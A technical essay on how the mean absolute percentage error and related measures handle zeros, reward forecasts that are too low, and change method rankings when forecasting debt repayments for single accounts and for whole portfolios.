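*Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (Berry and West, 2018) defines the zero-adjusted absolute percentage error (ZAPE) for forecasts of shop sales. ZAPE equals the absolute percentage error when the actual value is positive. When the actual value is zero, it equals a penalty l(f) that increases with the forecast f. *Bayesian Computation in Dynamic Latent Factor Models* (Lavine, Cron and West, 2020) uses the simplest version, l(f) = f.

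For small counts this is reasonable. West explains that forecasting one sale when there are none then costs the same as forecasting none when there is one. For money, the penalty depends on the currency unit, and in pounds it gives the zero version of the borrower the same scores as the £1 floor. West also derives the best forecast. With no constraint on the total, it is zero whenever

k × π₀ / (1 − π₀) ≥ 1,

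where π₀ is the probability of a zero and k is the harmonic mean of the positive outcomes (one divided by the average of one over each outcome). Here k is £800, so a chance of non-payment of just 0.125% is enough to make £0 the best forecast.

West recognised that a penalty of f can push forecasts to zero too aggressively and suggested bounded penalties, such as f/(1 + f) or the smaller of f and 1. In pounds, both are close to 1 for any sizeable forecast, so they work like capping the error at 100% when the repayment is zero. If the payers split as before, £1,000 is the best forecast until the chance of non-payment passes 43%, and £0 is best after that. A penalty of f²/1,400,000 makes the mean the best forecast for the zero version of this borrower, but the right constant depends on the borrower's distribution, which is what the lender is trying to forecast.

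Another way to handle zero repayments is to divide the total absolute error by total repayments, as WAPE does. This fails only if nobody repays anything. *Mean-based error measures for intermittent demand forecasting* (2014) argues that almost all known measures rank forecasters incorrectly on series with many zeros. It proposes comparing forecasts with the mean of the underlying process instead of with individual outcomes. A lender knows that mean in a simulation but would have to estimate it for real borrowers.

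### Zeros in published results and software

The treatment of zeros can change a study's conclusions. Yanchenko and colleagues forecast how much American households would spend each week on a category of supermarket goods. They calculated MAPE only for weeks with some spending and ZAPE for all weeks, using the penalty f/(1 + f) for weeks without spending. The table gives the median scores for a model based on each household's previous spending in the category.

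| Households | MAPE, zeros left out | ZAPE, zeros included |
|---|---|---|
| High spending | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Moderate spending | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Low spending | 0.46 | 0.65 |

Low-spending households look the most predictable by MAPE, but high-spending households do by ZAPE. Yanchenko and colleagues used the best point forecast for each score, so the difference between the columns comes from both the added zeros and the change of forecast. The model given the household's total spending that week had the lowest median on both scores in all three groups.

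Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, compared Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 with classical methods on 7,200 simulated series from nine processes. One process imitated products that sell in only 30% of periods. The chance that one of these series has no zeros in the 12 scored periods is about one in two million, so MAPE is undefined for practically all 800 of them. The researchers therefore used a different main score and put MAPE in the supporting information. Before making any forecasts, they had also adjusted two other processes to keep the simulated values well above zero. TimesFM-3 showed no advantage over simple benchmarks on the rare-sales series, a finding that a study relying on MAPE would have had to omit.

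*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* reports a MAPE of 16.6% and a mean absolute error of 14.6 for bike rentals in Seoul in a 2026 comparison, and attributes the high percentage to periods of low demand. This evidence is weaker because the paper does not report the MAPE without those periods, so the size of their effect is unclear.

Common software tends to use a tiny floor, which makes the result so large that an analyst can hardly miss it. The documentation for *sklearn.metrics.mean_absolute_percentage_error*, a function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, has an example with actuals of 1, 0, 2.4 and 7 and forecasts of 1.2, 0.1, 2.4 and 8. The function returns about 113 trillion, which implies a floor of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Without the zero actual, the MAPE would be 11%.

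Other packages also set a floor on the denominator, but its size varies. According to Posit's *metric_mean_absolute_percentage_error*, the R version of the machine-learning library Keras uses 10⁻⁷ by default. A £700 forecast for a borrower who repays nothing would have an error ratio of 7 billion with that floor and about 3 × 10¹⁸ with scikit-learn's. TorchMetrics' *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE)* also describes a small floor and warns of very large results.

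HydroErr, a Python package for comparing simulated and observed data, has an option that deletes a pair if either the observed or the simulated value is zero. If a lender used this option, the score would leave out a forecast of £0 for a borrower who repaid £1,000, along with all the borrowers who repaid nothing.

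## Why MAPE rewards forecasts that are too low

Small repayments dominate the MAPE, so a forecaster can improve the score by choosing lower forecasts, which are closer to those repayments. For the three-outcome borrower, a forecast of £50 has an expected APE of 75%, while a forecast of the true mean, £710, has one of 290%.

### Which errors cost more

For a given repayment, MAPE penalises a forecast that is too high no more than one that is too low by the same amount, contrary to a common claim. If a borrower repays £500, forecasts of £450 and £550 both have an absolute percentage error of 10%.

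For a given forecast, the absolute percentage error (APE) is larger when the borrower repays less than forecast than when they repay more by the same amount, because the error is divided by the actual repayment. A forecast of £500 has an APE of 11% if the borrower repays £450 and 9% if the borrower repays £550. The difference grows with the size of the error. Repayments of £50 and £950 are both £450 away from the forecast, but their APEs are 900% and 47%.

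Kolassa explains in an answer on the statistics site Cross Validated that the penalties also have different limits. Repayments and forecasts cannot be negative, so a forecast that is too low can miss by at most the whole repayment, an APE of 100%. The APE of a forecast that is too high has no upper limit.

In *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, the statistician Rob Hyndman traces the confusion over MAPE's asymmetry through the forecasting literature. Makridakis claimed in 1993 that a forecast above the actual value has a larger absolute percentage error (APE) than one equally far below it. His example compared a forecast of 100 for an actual of 150, with an APE of 33%, to a forecast of 150 for an actual of 100, with an APE of 50%. The example does not support the claim because it changes the actual as well as the direction of the error. Goodwin and Lawton pointed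 out in 1999 that forecasts of 90 and 110 for an actual of 100 have the same APE. Hyndman also admits that his 2006 paper with Koehler, *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, stated the asymmetry the wrong way round.

A forecaster has to pick one number before knowing the outcome, so the relevant comparison is between the errors a given forecast could produce. The textbook chapter *Error measures* illustrates this with two possible outcomes, low and high. Suppose a borrower will repay either £100 or £1,000. Forecasting £100 gives an error of 90% if the borrower repays £1,000, and forecasting £1,000 gives an error of 900% if the borrower repays £100. The low forecast therefore has the better expected score unless the high repayment is at least ten times as likely as the low one.

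### The forecast with the lowest expected APE

Let x be the forecast and f(y) the probability density of the repayment y. The expected APE has one part for repayments below the forecast and another for repayments above it:

S(x) = ∫₀ˣ ((x − y) / y) f(y) dy + ∫ₓ^∞ ((y − x) / y) f(y) dy

Raising the forecast by £1 adds 1/y to the APE of every repayment below x and subtracts 1/y from the APE of every repayment above x. The derivative is therefore

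S′(x) = ∫₀ˣ f(y)/y dy − ∫ₓ^∞ f(y)/y dy.

Changing x also moves the limits of the integrals, but the error at y = x is zero, so this adds nothing to the derivative. The derivative never decreases as x increases, so the expected APE is lowest where the derivative is zero. There, half of the total of f(y)/y lies below the forecast and half lies above it. Dividing f(y)/y by its total turns it into a probability density, and the forecast with the lowest expected APE is the median of that density. Gneiting calls it the (−1)-median, because the density weights each outcome by y to the power of −1.

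Gneiting also proves, more generally, that if an analyst multiplies a scoring function by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best forecast is the same summary as before, but of the distribution reweighted by that weight. The APE is the absolute error multiplied by 1/y. The median minimises the expected absolute error, so the median of the distribution reweighted by 1/y minimises the expected APE.

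With separate possible outcomes, sums replace the integrals. For the three-outcome borrower, the reweighting gives the following.

| Repayment | Probability | Probability ÷ repayment | Reweighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | 0.2 | 0.0040 | 80% |
| £500 | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 8% |
| £1,000 | 0.6 | 0.0006 | 12% |

The £50 outcome has more than half of the reweighted probability, so the best forecast is £50.

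| Forecast | Expected APE |
|---|---|
| £0 | 100% |
| £50 | 75% |
| £500 | 210% |
| £710 (the mean) | 290% |
| £1,000 (the median) | 400% |

Full repayment is the most likely outcome, but forecasting it gives the worst score in the table. Forecasting zero always gives a MAPE of 100% when repayments are positive, so a lender whose model has a MAPE above 100% could improve its score by forecasting zero for every borrower.

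Even an unlikely low repayment can have this effect. If the probabilities of the other two outcomes stay in a 3:1 ratio, £50 is the best forecast whenever its probability is above 5.9%, although the mean repayment at 5.9% is £826. The best forecast is £500 if the probability of a £50 repayment is between 1.2% and 5.9%, and £1,000 if it is below 1.2%.

Squaring the percentage errors still rewards forecasts that are too low. Gneiting showed that the best forecast under that score is the mean of 1/y divided by the mean of 1/y², which is £61 for this borrower.

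The best forecast under APE is never above the median, as Yanchenko and colleagues note, because dividing by the outcome gives smaller amounts more weight. But it can be above the mean. If a borrower repays £1,000 with probability 0.9 and £500 with probability 0.1, the mean is £950 and the best forecast is £1,000, which has an expected APE of 10%, compared with 13.5% for the mean. For borrowers like this, who will almost certainly repay in full, MAPE rewards forecasts that are too high.

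The bias can also occur without a skewed distribution. *Error measures* gives the example of a fair die, for which the mean and median are both 3.5. The expected APE is 71% for a forecast of 3.5, 61% for a forecast of 3, and 52% for a forecast of 2, which is the lowest any forecast can achieve. Kolassa attributes this to the large spread of the outcomes relative to their mean.

When the spread is narrower, the mean can score as well as any other forecast. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* gives the example of a quantity that equals 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Every forecast from 1 to 2, including the mean of 2, has the lowest possible expected APE, 40%.

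### Lognormal repayments

If the repayment is lognormal with parameters μ and σ, the (-1)-median has a simple formula. Dividing the density by y multiplies the normal density of the logarithm by e to the power of minus that logarithm. Completing the square shows that the result is another normal density with the same σ and a mean of μ − σ². The median of the reweighted distribution is therefore exp(μ − σ²). West points out that this is also the mode of the original distribution, meaning the point where its density is highest. Since the mean is exp(μ + σ²/2),

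best forecast under APE = mean × exp(−1.5σ²).

For a borrower with a median repayment of £1,000 and σ = 1, the mean repayment is £1,649. Forecasting the mean gives an expected APE of 197%, and forecasting the median gives 113%. Forecasting the (-1)-median gives 68%, although it is only £368, less than a quarter of the mean, and the borrower has an 84% chance of repaying more. A forecast of zero gives 100%, which is better than both the mean and the median.

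The expected APE of any forecast exp(μ + c) is

exp(c + σ²/2) × (2Φ(c/σ + σ) − 1) + 1 − 2Φ(c/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The following table uses this formula to show how the effect depends on σ.

| σ | Best forecast as a share of the mean | Expected APE of the best forecast | Expected APE of the median | Expected APE of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
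| 0.3 | 87% | 24% | 25% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 38% | 43% | 50% |
| 1 | 22% | 68% | 113% | 197% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 87% | 267% | 871% |

Scoring the mean by MAPE does little harm when repayments are fairly predictable, but once σ passes about 0.75, the true mean scores worse than a forecast of zero. Individual borrowers' repayments often vary more than that, while the total for a large group usually varies much less.

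### Gneiting's simulation

Gneiting tested several scores on 100,000 simulated daily values of a volatile asset. Each value is the square of a normally distributed number with a mean of zero. The variance of that number changes daily:

today's variance = 0.20 × yesterday's value + 0.75 × yesterday's variance + 0.05

The long-run average value is 1. The "statistician" knows the formula and forecasts the true mean for each day. The "optimist" always forecasts 5 and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The table shows their average scores, with percentage errors written as ratios, so 1 means 100%.

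| Forecaster | APE | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error (divides by the forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 258,000 | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 1,396,000 | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 14,000 | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The statistician's APE is about 18 times the pessimist's, even though the pessimist forecasts one twentieth of the average value every day. Gneiting then added a forecaster who knows that APE is the score and always forecasts 0.0000000001. This forecaster's average APE was 1.00.

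The squares of normal variables are so often close to zero that the expected APE is infinite. For the tiny values that dominate the average, the APE is approximately the forecast divided by the actual, so a constant forecast's score is almost proportional to its size. The optimist's forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, and its APE is also about 100 times as high, so the score measures almost nothing about skill. The same bias appears in the lognormal results, where the expected APE is finite.

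Relative error divides by the forecast, which favours high forecasts, so the optimist scores best. For the three-outcome borrower, the best forecast by this measure is £1,000, with an error of 29%, compared with 49% for the mean.

The "symmetric" MAPE, which divides by the average of the forecast and the actual, also does not make the mean the best forecast. For an actual of 10, *Error measures* calculates an error of 10.5% for a forecast of 9 and 9.5% for a forecast of 11, so the score favours the higher forecast. For the three-outcome borrower, the best forecast is again £1,000, which scores 50%, compared with 62% for the mean.

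### When percentage error is a reasonable goal

The (-1)-median is the right forecast to report if the harm from an error is proportional to its size relative to the outcome, because it minimises the expected APE. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* suggests that relative errors matter in finance, where people often measure gains and losses in relative terms. It recommends MAPE mainly for quantities that stay well above zero, such as the prices of expensive goods.

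The case for dividing the error by the actual outcome is weaker for repayments. An investor who cares about the rate of return on a debt would want to divide by the price paid, which is known in advance. This does not change the best forecast for that debt, whereas dividing by the eventual repayment does.

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) argues against scoring forecasts of COVID-19 deaths by relative error. A forecast of 200 deaths when 400 occur deserves a larger penalty than a forecast of 2 when 4 occur, but MAPE scores both as 50% errors. The same argument applies to lending, since a £200 error costs a lender 100 times as much as a £2 error.

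Anyone who wants to minimise MAPE can train a model to do so directly. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* shows that this is the same as median regression (which minimises absolute errors) with each observation weighted by one over its actual value. Standard software for quantile regression accepts such weights.

The same study compared this method with ordinary median regression on simulated data. Each model learned a wavy curve from 1,000 noisy points, then predicted another 1,000. The researchers repeated the test after shifting the curve upwards by different amounts.

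| Upward shift | MAPE after training on absolute error | MAPE after training on MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 187.8% | 100.1% |
| 1 | 51.4% | 39.5% |
| 2.5 | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| 25 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Training for MAPE helped only when the values were close to zero. Part of the gain came from predicting zero or close to it where noise could make the actual value either positive or negative. Such predictions guarantee an error of about 100%.

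Training on MAPE can also make a model neglect large values. In *A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling*, Vanegas Arias, Lensu and Ruiz Palacios constructed a signal that usually lies between 1 and 2 but occasionally jumps as high as 11, and compared two estimates of it. The first had random errors of about 15% throughout. The second matched the high periods exactly and was constant elsewhere. MAPE was lower for the first estimate (0.113 against 0.199), while mean squared error was lower for the second (0.107 against 0.215). A lender that gets most of its money from a few large repayments would probably prefer the second.

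A forecaster who already has a predictive distribution can find the forecast that minimizes expected MAPE, called the (-1)-median, without retraining anything. With simulated draws, the forecaster weights each draw by one over its value, sorts the draws, and finds the point where the cumulative weight reaches half of the total. In *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series*, Berry, Helman and West (2018) forecast supermarket sales this way, reporting the (-1)-median when the score was MAPE and the median when it was absolute error. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* notes that typical users of percentage errors report some other number because they rarely have a full distribution.

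This calculation is unreliable with too few draws. With nine draws for the three-outcome borrower, a single £50 draw makes the calculated (-1)-median £50. There is a 13% chance that none of the nine draws is £50, and the result is then £500 or £1,000.

### Why this does not rescue scoring the mean

Gneiting argues that whoever requests a point forecast should either announce the score in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and use a score suited to that quantity. A lender that asks for the mean and scores it by MAPE gives forecasters contradictory instructions.

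Under such a rule, forecasters can improve their scores by making their forecasts worse. If a forecaster cuts every possible repayment in the forecast for the three-outcome borrower by 10%, the mean falls from £710 to £639 and the expected APE falls from 290% to 263%. *Error measures* warns that a statistically skilled forecaster could apply this kind of "fudge factor" to the output of forecasting software. *Mean absolute percentage error and bias in economic forecasting* (McKenzie, 2011) develops a theoretical model in which forecasters may lower their predictions when their loss depends on the APE. The model shows that the incentive exists but doesn't measure how often forecasters act on it.

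Even when every forecaster is honest, if a lender compares several models, some will forecast too low by accident, and MAPE will tend to give them better scores. Tofallis concludes in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* that choosing between methods by MAPE systematically selects those whose predictions are too low.

Ebrahim and colleagues attribute a change in their ranking of forecasting methods to the asymmetry. On one simulated process, MAPE ranked the seasonal naive method, which repeats the value from the previous season, first and the statistical method AutoARIMA third. A scaled absolute error ranked AutoARIMA first for all series with at least 48 observations. The two scores also weight periods and series differently, so the comparison does not show how much of the change came from the asymmetry.

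A lender could avoid the contradiction by extracting the (-1)-median from each predictive distribution and scoring that by MAPE. Gneiting proves that forecasters cannot then improve their expected score by misreporting their distributions. But the score would assess only the (-1)-median, which is not what the lender needs. Suppose one model gives the three-outcome borrower a 6% chance of repaying £50 and another gives the true 20%, with the other outcomes in the same 3:1 ratio. Their means are about £826 and £710, but both have a (-1)-median of £50 and an expected APE of 75%, so a debt buyer could not use the score to choose between them for pricing.

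Hewamalage and colleagues report that Kolassa recommends producing a separate point forecast for each error measure. A lender that follows this advice would still need a forecast of the mean for its accounts, and a score suited to the mean to check that forecast.

### What low forecasts cost a lender

*Error measures* argues that forecasts are only useful for the decisions they improve, so the harm from a low forecast depends on how it is used. Suppose a debt buyer is bidding for 10,000 debts from borrowers like the three-outcome one and wants to collect twice what it pays. It should bid up to £3.55 million, because it will collect about £7.1 million. If it used the forecast with the best expected APE, it would expect to collect £500,000, bid no more than £250,000, and lose the sale to almost any competitor with a reasonable forecast.

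A bank that relied on forecasts that are too low would set aside too much money. If each borrower owes £1,000, the mean shortfall is £290, ignoring interest and the timing of payments. A repayment forecast of £50 implies a shortfall of £950, more than three times as much. The bank could not use the excess for new lending.

Low forecasts can also lead lenders to give up on borrowers too early. If collecting from the three-outcome borrower costs £100, a lender relying on a forecast of £50 would not try to collect, even though the mean repayment is £710.

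The reductions also differ between borrowers, which distorts comparisons. One borrower might be certain to repay £400, while another's repayment is lognormal with a median of £1,000 and σ = 1. The (-1)-medians are £400 and £368, so a collector with time for only one would choose the first, even though the second repays about four times as much on average.

Some lenders may have good reasons to forecast cautiously, for example because overpaying for debts is worse than missing a purchase. They should then choose a quantile that reflects those costs. The (-1)-median is also a quantile, but its level depends on how variable the repayments are, not on those costs. For lognormal repayments, it is the 38% quantile when σ is 0.3, the 16% quantile when σ is 1 and the 7% quantile when σ is 1.5.

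## Accounts, cohorts and portfolios: when the bias changes which method wins

MAPE's bias towards low forecasts weakens as a lender adds accounts together, because a total varies less, relative to its size, than a single account does. The ranking of two forecasting methods can therefore reverse when the lender scores the portfolio total instead of individual accounts.

The table shows this for groups of independent three-outcome borrowers. One forecast is the true mean of the group's total and the other is 10% lower.

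| Borrowers | Mean total | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Expected APE of the mean | Expected APE of the lower forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £710 | 54% | 290% | 263% |
| 10 | £7,100 | 17% | 15% | 16% |
| 100 | £71,000 | 5.4% | 4.3% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | £710,000 | 1.7% | 1.4% | 10% |

The standard deviation of a sum of independent amounts grows only with the square root of their number, so for 1,000 borrowers it is £383 × √1,000, or about £12,100. The average error is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 1.4% of the total. The lower forecast scores better for one borrower, but the mean scores slightly better with as few as ten.

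When σ is small, it is close to the standard deviation as a share of the mean, so the exp(−1.5σ²) rule for lognormal repayments gives a rough idea of the remaining bias. The best forecast under APE is 78% below the mean when σ is 1, 13% below when it is 0.3, and 0.4% below when it is 0.05. For the 1,000 borrowers, the best forecast is a few hundred pounds below £710,000.

Grouping also complicates comparisons between lenders. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected APE of 15% on a cohort of ten such borrowers and 1.4% on a cohort of 1,000. If a lender averages the APE over its cohorts, its MAPE will rise when it starts buying smaller ones, even if its forecasts are no worse.

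### Borrowers who move together

The figures above assume that borrowers repay independently of one another. In practice, a recession affects many borrowers at once, and so does a decision to close a call centre or take more people to court.

Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. In a good economy, the probabilities of repaying £1,000, £500 and £50 are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In a bad one, they are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Each borrower on their own has the same distribution as before, with a mean of £710. But 1,000 borrowers will now repay a total of about £805,000 in a good economy or £615,000 in a bad one, and the expected APE of the £710,000 forecast is about 14%, ten times as high as with independent borrowers. The best forecast under APE falls to about £630,000, 11% below the mean.

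The correlation between any two borrowers in this example is only 0.06. If every pair has correlation ρ, the ratio of the total's standard deviation to its mean is at least √ρ times the same ratio for one borrower, however many borrowers there are. Here that minimum is 13%, so the bias would remain in a portfolio of a million accounts.

Baynes and colleagues assume that accounts in the Arrow Global model are independent, except that they compete for places in the more intensive collection strategy. Their 95% interval for 1,000 accounts implies a standard deviation of about 0.9% of the total, which would make the bias negligible. They explain that Arrow Global considers people in default to be largely out of step with the wider economy, and that it adds economic scenarios at a later stage. That may be reasonable for old consumer debts, but the interval does not include the risk of a downturn,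 so it is a poor guide to how far actual collections will differ from the forecast.

### Only means add up

A debt buyer needs a value for each account and a value for the portfolio, and the account values should add up to the portfolio value. Forecasters call such a set of forecasts coherent. Mean forecasts are always coherent, but forecasts that minimise expected APE are not. For 1,000 three-outcome borrowers, the account forecasts that minimise expected APE are £50 each, or £50,000 in total, while the portfolio forecast that minimises it is almost £710,000. Using £50,000 as the portfolio forecast would give an APE of about 93%.

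*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (Kolassa, 2022) works through an example with two quantities and their sum. Each quantity follows a gamma distribution with density y × e^(−y), which has a mean of 2 and a median of about 1.68. Dividing this density by y leaves e^(−y), so the (-1)-median is the median of that distribution, 0.69. In the table, the two quantities are borrowers' repayments in hundreds of pounds.

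| Score | Best forecast for each borrower | Sum of the two | Best forecast of the total, independent | Best forecast of the total, correlation 0.78 | Best forecast of the total, correlation −0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | £200 | £400 | £400 | £400 | £400 |
| Absolute error | £168 | £336 | £367 | £342 | £383 |
| APE | £69 | £139 | £267 | £167 | £356 |

When the borrowers are independent, the best forecast of the total under APE is almost twice the sum of the best individual forecasts. When they are strongly correlated, the best forecast of the total is only £167, because grouping them removes little of the variation.

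Kolassa concludes that squared error is the right score for point forecasts that must add up, and that absolute error is suitable only when the distributions are symmetric. A forecaster could still search for the set of forecasts that adds up and has the lowest expected MAPE, but Kolassa thinks anyone who wants this is deeply confused about their goal.

### When the score measures the training

A forecasting model learns by minimising a penalty on past data, called its training loss. The loss determines which summary of the distribution the model forecasts. If three models each learn the three-outcome borrower's repayment distribution exactly, but train on squared error, absolute error and APE respectively, they will forecast £710, £1,000 and £50.

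| Training loss | Forecast | Expected APE | Expected absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | £710 | 290% | £348 | £383 |
| Absolute error | £1,000 | 400% | £290 | £480 |
| APE | £50 | 75% | £660 | £763 |

Each model scores best on the measure that matches its training. An analyst who saw only the APE column would conclude that the third model was far better at predicting repayment than the others, although all three have the same information.

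Hewamalage and colleagues describe a version of this mistake in published research. Some researchers train only their own proposed method on absolute error, train all of its competitors on squared error, and then compare the methods by mean absolute error. This gives the proposed method an advantage unrelated to its design. The same thing would happen in lending if an analyst tuned a new model to minimise MAPE and compared it with an existing model that forecasts the mean.

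If every method produces a full distribution, the analyst can take from each one the summary that is best for the score in use, so that no method loses points for reporting the wrong summary. Berry and colleagues did this for daily sales of three spaghetti products in one supermarket, forecasting 1 to 14 days ahead. Their benchmark modelled the number of packets sold each day. Their new method first modelled the number of customers buying the product and then how many packets each bought. One version also used a day-of-week pattern estimated from all the spaghetti sold in the store.

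Averaged over the 14 days, the version with the shared weekly pattern beat the benchmark for all three products, by 1.4%, 2.6% and 1.6% in absolute error and by 3.4%, 4.3% and 1.6% in MAPE. For the first product, the version without the shared pattern had about the same absolute error as the benchmark but a lower MAPE at every horizon. Matching the summary of the forecast distribution to the score makes the comparison fair, but the two scores still weight different parts of the distribution, so the size of a model's improvement can depend on which score is used.

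These gains are small. The researchers reported each model's lowest test error across five settings of one parameter, so the figures are somewhat optimistic for all the models.

The remedy needs a complete distribution, including the rare large amounts. Berry and colleagues considered leaving the distribution of unusually large purchases unspecified, but that would have let them bound only the median and other quantiles, not the mean, so they sampled large purchases from past ones instead. A lender would have the same difficulty with occasional lump-sum settlements, which may be too rare to model well but make up a large part of the mean.

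### Does the choice of score usually change the ranking?

Fildes and Makridakis (1988) argued in *Forecasting and loss functions* that matching the training loss to the score was impractical because people use the same forecast for many purposes. They also found little evidence that matching would change how methods compare.

In *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, Koutsandreas, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) reviewed the error measures most common in research and business and ran a large-scale comparison to see whether the choice of measure changes how forecasting methods rank. They found only small discrepancies between the measures, especially between measures of the same type, such as two percentage errors. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, the study also showed that with a large sample, many measures agree on which methods are consistently best, and that training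 on one measure and scoring by another has an insignificant effect on accuracy. Hewamalage and colleagues also cite a 2006 study in which training on a mixture of MAPE, absolute error and squared error gave better forecasts than training on just one of them, even when only one was used for scoring.

This is serious evidence against the claim that MAPE usually picks the wrong method, but how far it applies to repayments depends on how variable they are. For lognormal repayments with σ = 0.3, the expected APE from forecasting the mean is less than three percentage points above the minimum. A method with better information can easily make up that gap, so most measures should agree. When σ is 1, the gap is about 129 points, and a poor method that forecasts low can beat an excellent one that forecasts the mean. The finding is therefore plausible for the totals of large cohorts. It is weak evidence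 about single accounts, where many borrowers repay nothing and MAPE may not exist.

Ranks also hide the most important problem with MAPE. If an analyst ranks the methods on each series and then averages the ranks, a method with an APE of 100,000% on one account only comes last on that account. If a lender averages the APEs instead, that one error can dominate the method's score.

The closest recent data to a lender's are in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026), which compares 25 methods of forecasting how much 1,887 business customers would spend each month in a marketplace for hiring on-site technicians. Like borrowers, these customers are erratic individually and much steadier together. In a typical month, the median customer's spending moves by 32% of its average level, and the market total by 7%.

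Their results partly support the ranking study. They used two measures, one based on absolute errors and one on squared errors, each scaled by the error of a simple seasonal forecast. The same four methods were the most accurate on both, although in a different order, and the company's existing method ranked 22nd on one and 23rd on the other. Neither measure divides by the actual outcome, so their agreement does not show that MAPE would rank the methods similarly.

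The level of grouping made a much larger difference. The company's existing method takes last year's figure for the same month and adjusts it for recent growth. It came second of 19 on the market total, where no method was significantly better. On individual customers, it came 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. With the same 19 methods and dates at both levels, it came second on the total and 17th on individual customers.

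Islam and Mohammed tested the levels in between by sorting customers by size into groups and forecasting each group's total. By average rank, the existing method was fifth of 19 with a single group, 12th with five groups, 14th with 25, 16th with 125 and 17th with 625, when each group had about nine customers. Most of the drop occurred between one group and five, when each group still had more than 1,000 customers. Giving more weight to large customers did not explain the change, since it moved the method only from 23rd to 20th.

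The same pattern appeared in Walmart sales data, where a similar method ranked first of seven on total sales and last on sales of individual products in individual stores. On Australian tourism data, where even the smallest series are smooth, the method again fell from first to last, but only one of the six other methods was significantly better.

None of this reversal comes from MAPE's bias, because it appeared under other measures. A lender that finds one winner by account and another by portfolio therefore cannot assume that the score is at fault, since some methods are better at forecasting smooth totals and others at forecasting erratic individuals. MAPE's bias adds to this effect. *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) argues that what matters in a comparison is whether its ranking will hold for similar data in the future. By that standard, a lender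 pricing whole portfolios should rank methods on portfolios of about the size it buys, and a collections team deciding whom to call should rank them on accounts.

### Which accounts and months to score

Repayment takes years, so at any moment many accounts are unfinished. Suppose a lender forecasts that 1,000 borrowers will repay £710,000 over 24 months, and the records stop after 12 months with £355,000 received. If the analyst treats this as the final outcome, the forecast has an APE of 100% even if it is accurate, and a forecast half as large has an APE of zero. Scoring unfinished accounts in this way rewards low forecasts under any scoring function.

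Leaving out unfinished accounts creates a different bias. Accounts that close early usually do so because the borrower has repaid in full or the lender has written off the debt. The average then excludes people still paying £20 a month, whose repayments may be the hardest to forecast.

It is safer to score the first 12 months of the forecast against the first 12 months of payments for every account at least 12 months old. A seven-year forecast still needs accounts that are at least seven years old, and collection practices may have changed since then. Longer horizons also leave less data. When Islam and Mohammed extended their horizon from six months to 12, the number of customer forecasts they could score for each method fell from 11,516 to 7,200. The ranking of methods hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two horizons, but a lender would have to check this on its own accounts.

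Missing forecasts can also affect a ranking. The study scored only 1,887 of its 5,779 customers because its system made no forecast for those with less than 13 months of history. Four methods needed even more history and skipped about a tenth of the forecasts that the others made. Two of those four had the lowest average errors. On the forecasts that every method made, three methods had almost identical average ranks, and the best of the three had come fifth on average error. An analyst should therefore score every method on the same accounts and report how many accounts are missing.

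The choice between monthly and cumulative repayment matters too. Suppose a borrower is certain to repay £500 in one payment, which is equally likely to come in any of the next ten months. The mean forecast is £50 for each month and £500 in total. The forecast of the total has an APE of zero. In the monthly forecasts, the APE is 90% for the month of the payment and undefined for the other nine, when nothing is repaid. The monthly score therefore penalises uncertainty about timing, which matters little to a lender that cares only about the total. The cumulative score doesn't measure that uncertainty, which matters to a lender that needs the money to pay its own debts next month.

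Baynes and colleagues found this difference when they gave more simulation passes to accounts whose seven-year totals varied most. The variance of their estimate of total collections fell by 33%, but the curve of monthly collections became noisier. They suggest that accounts with predictable totals but uncertain timing got too few passes.

Cumulative scores are also slow to show a change in repayments. If a lender forecasts £10,000 a month from a cohort and receives it for 23 months, then only £5,000 in the 24th, the APE is 100% for that month but about 2% for the cumulative total. A large early error stays in every later cumulative total, so averaging the APE over 24 monthly cumulative totals counts a first-month error 24 times.

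### Is the difference between two methods real?

The Diebold–Mariano test is a common way to check whether one method is better than another. For each forecast, the analyst subtracts one method's penalty from the other's, then divides the average difference by its standard error. If the result is far from zero, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The usual version allows for correlation between errors close together in time, but not between accounts.

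Ignoring the correlation between accounts can make weak evidence look strong. If the score differences of any two accounts in a cohort have a correlation of ρ, then n accounts contain as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 accounts and a correlation of 0.05, this is about 20. The true standard error is seven times as large as the one an analyst would calculate by treating the accounts as independent.

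Islam and Mohammed pooled 66,068 errors in their test on individual customers and only 126 in their test on the market total. To check whether shared shocks explained the customer results, they averaged the score differences within each calendar month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods that had beaten the company's existing one remained significantly better. They also had up to eight forecasts per customer, which are not independent either. When they kept one random forecast per customer, the difference in average rank needed for significance rose from 0.37 to 0.92, but the ranking barely changed.

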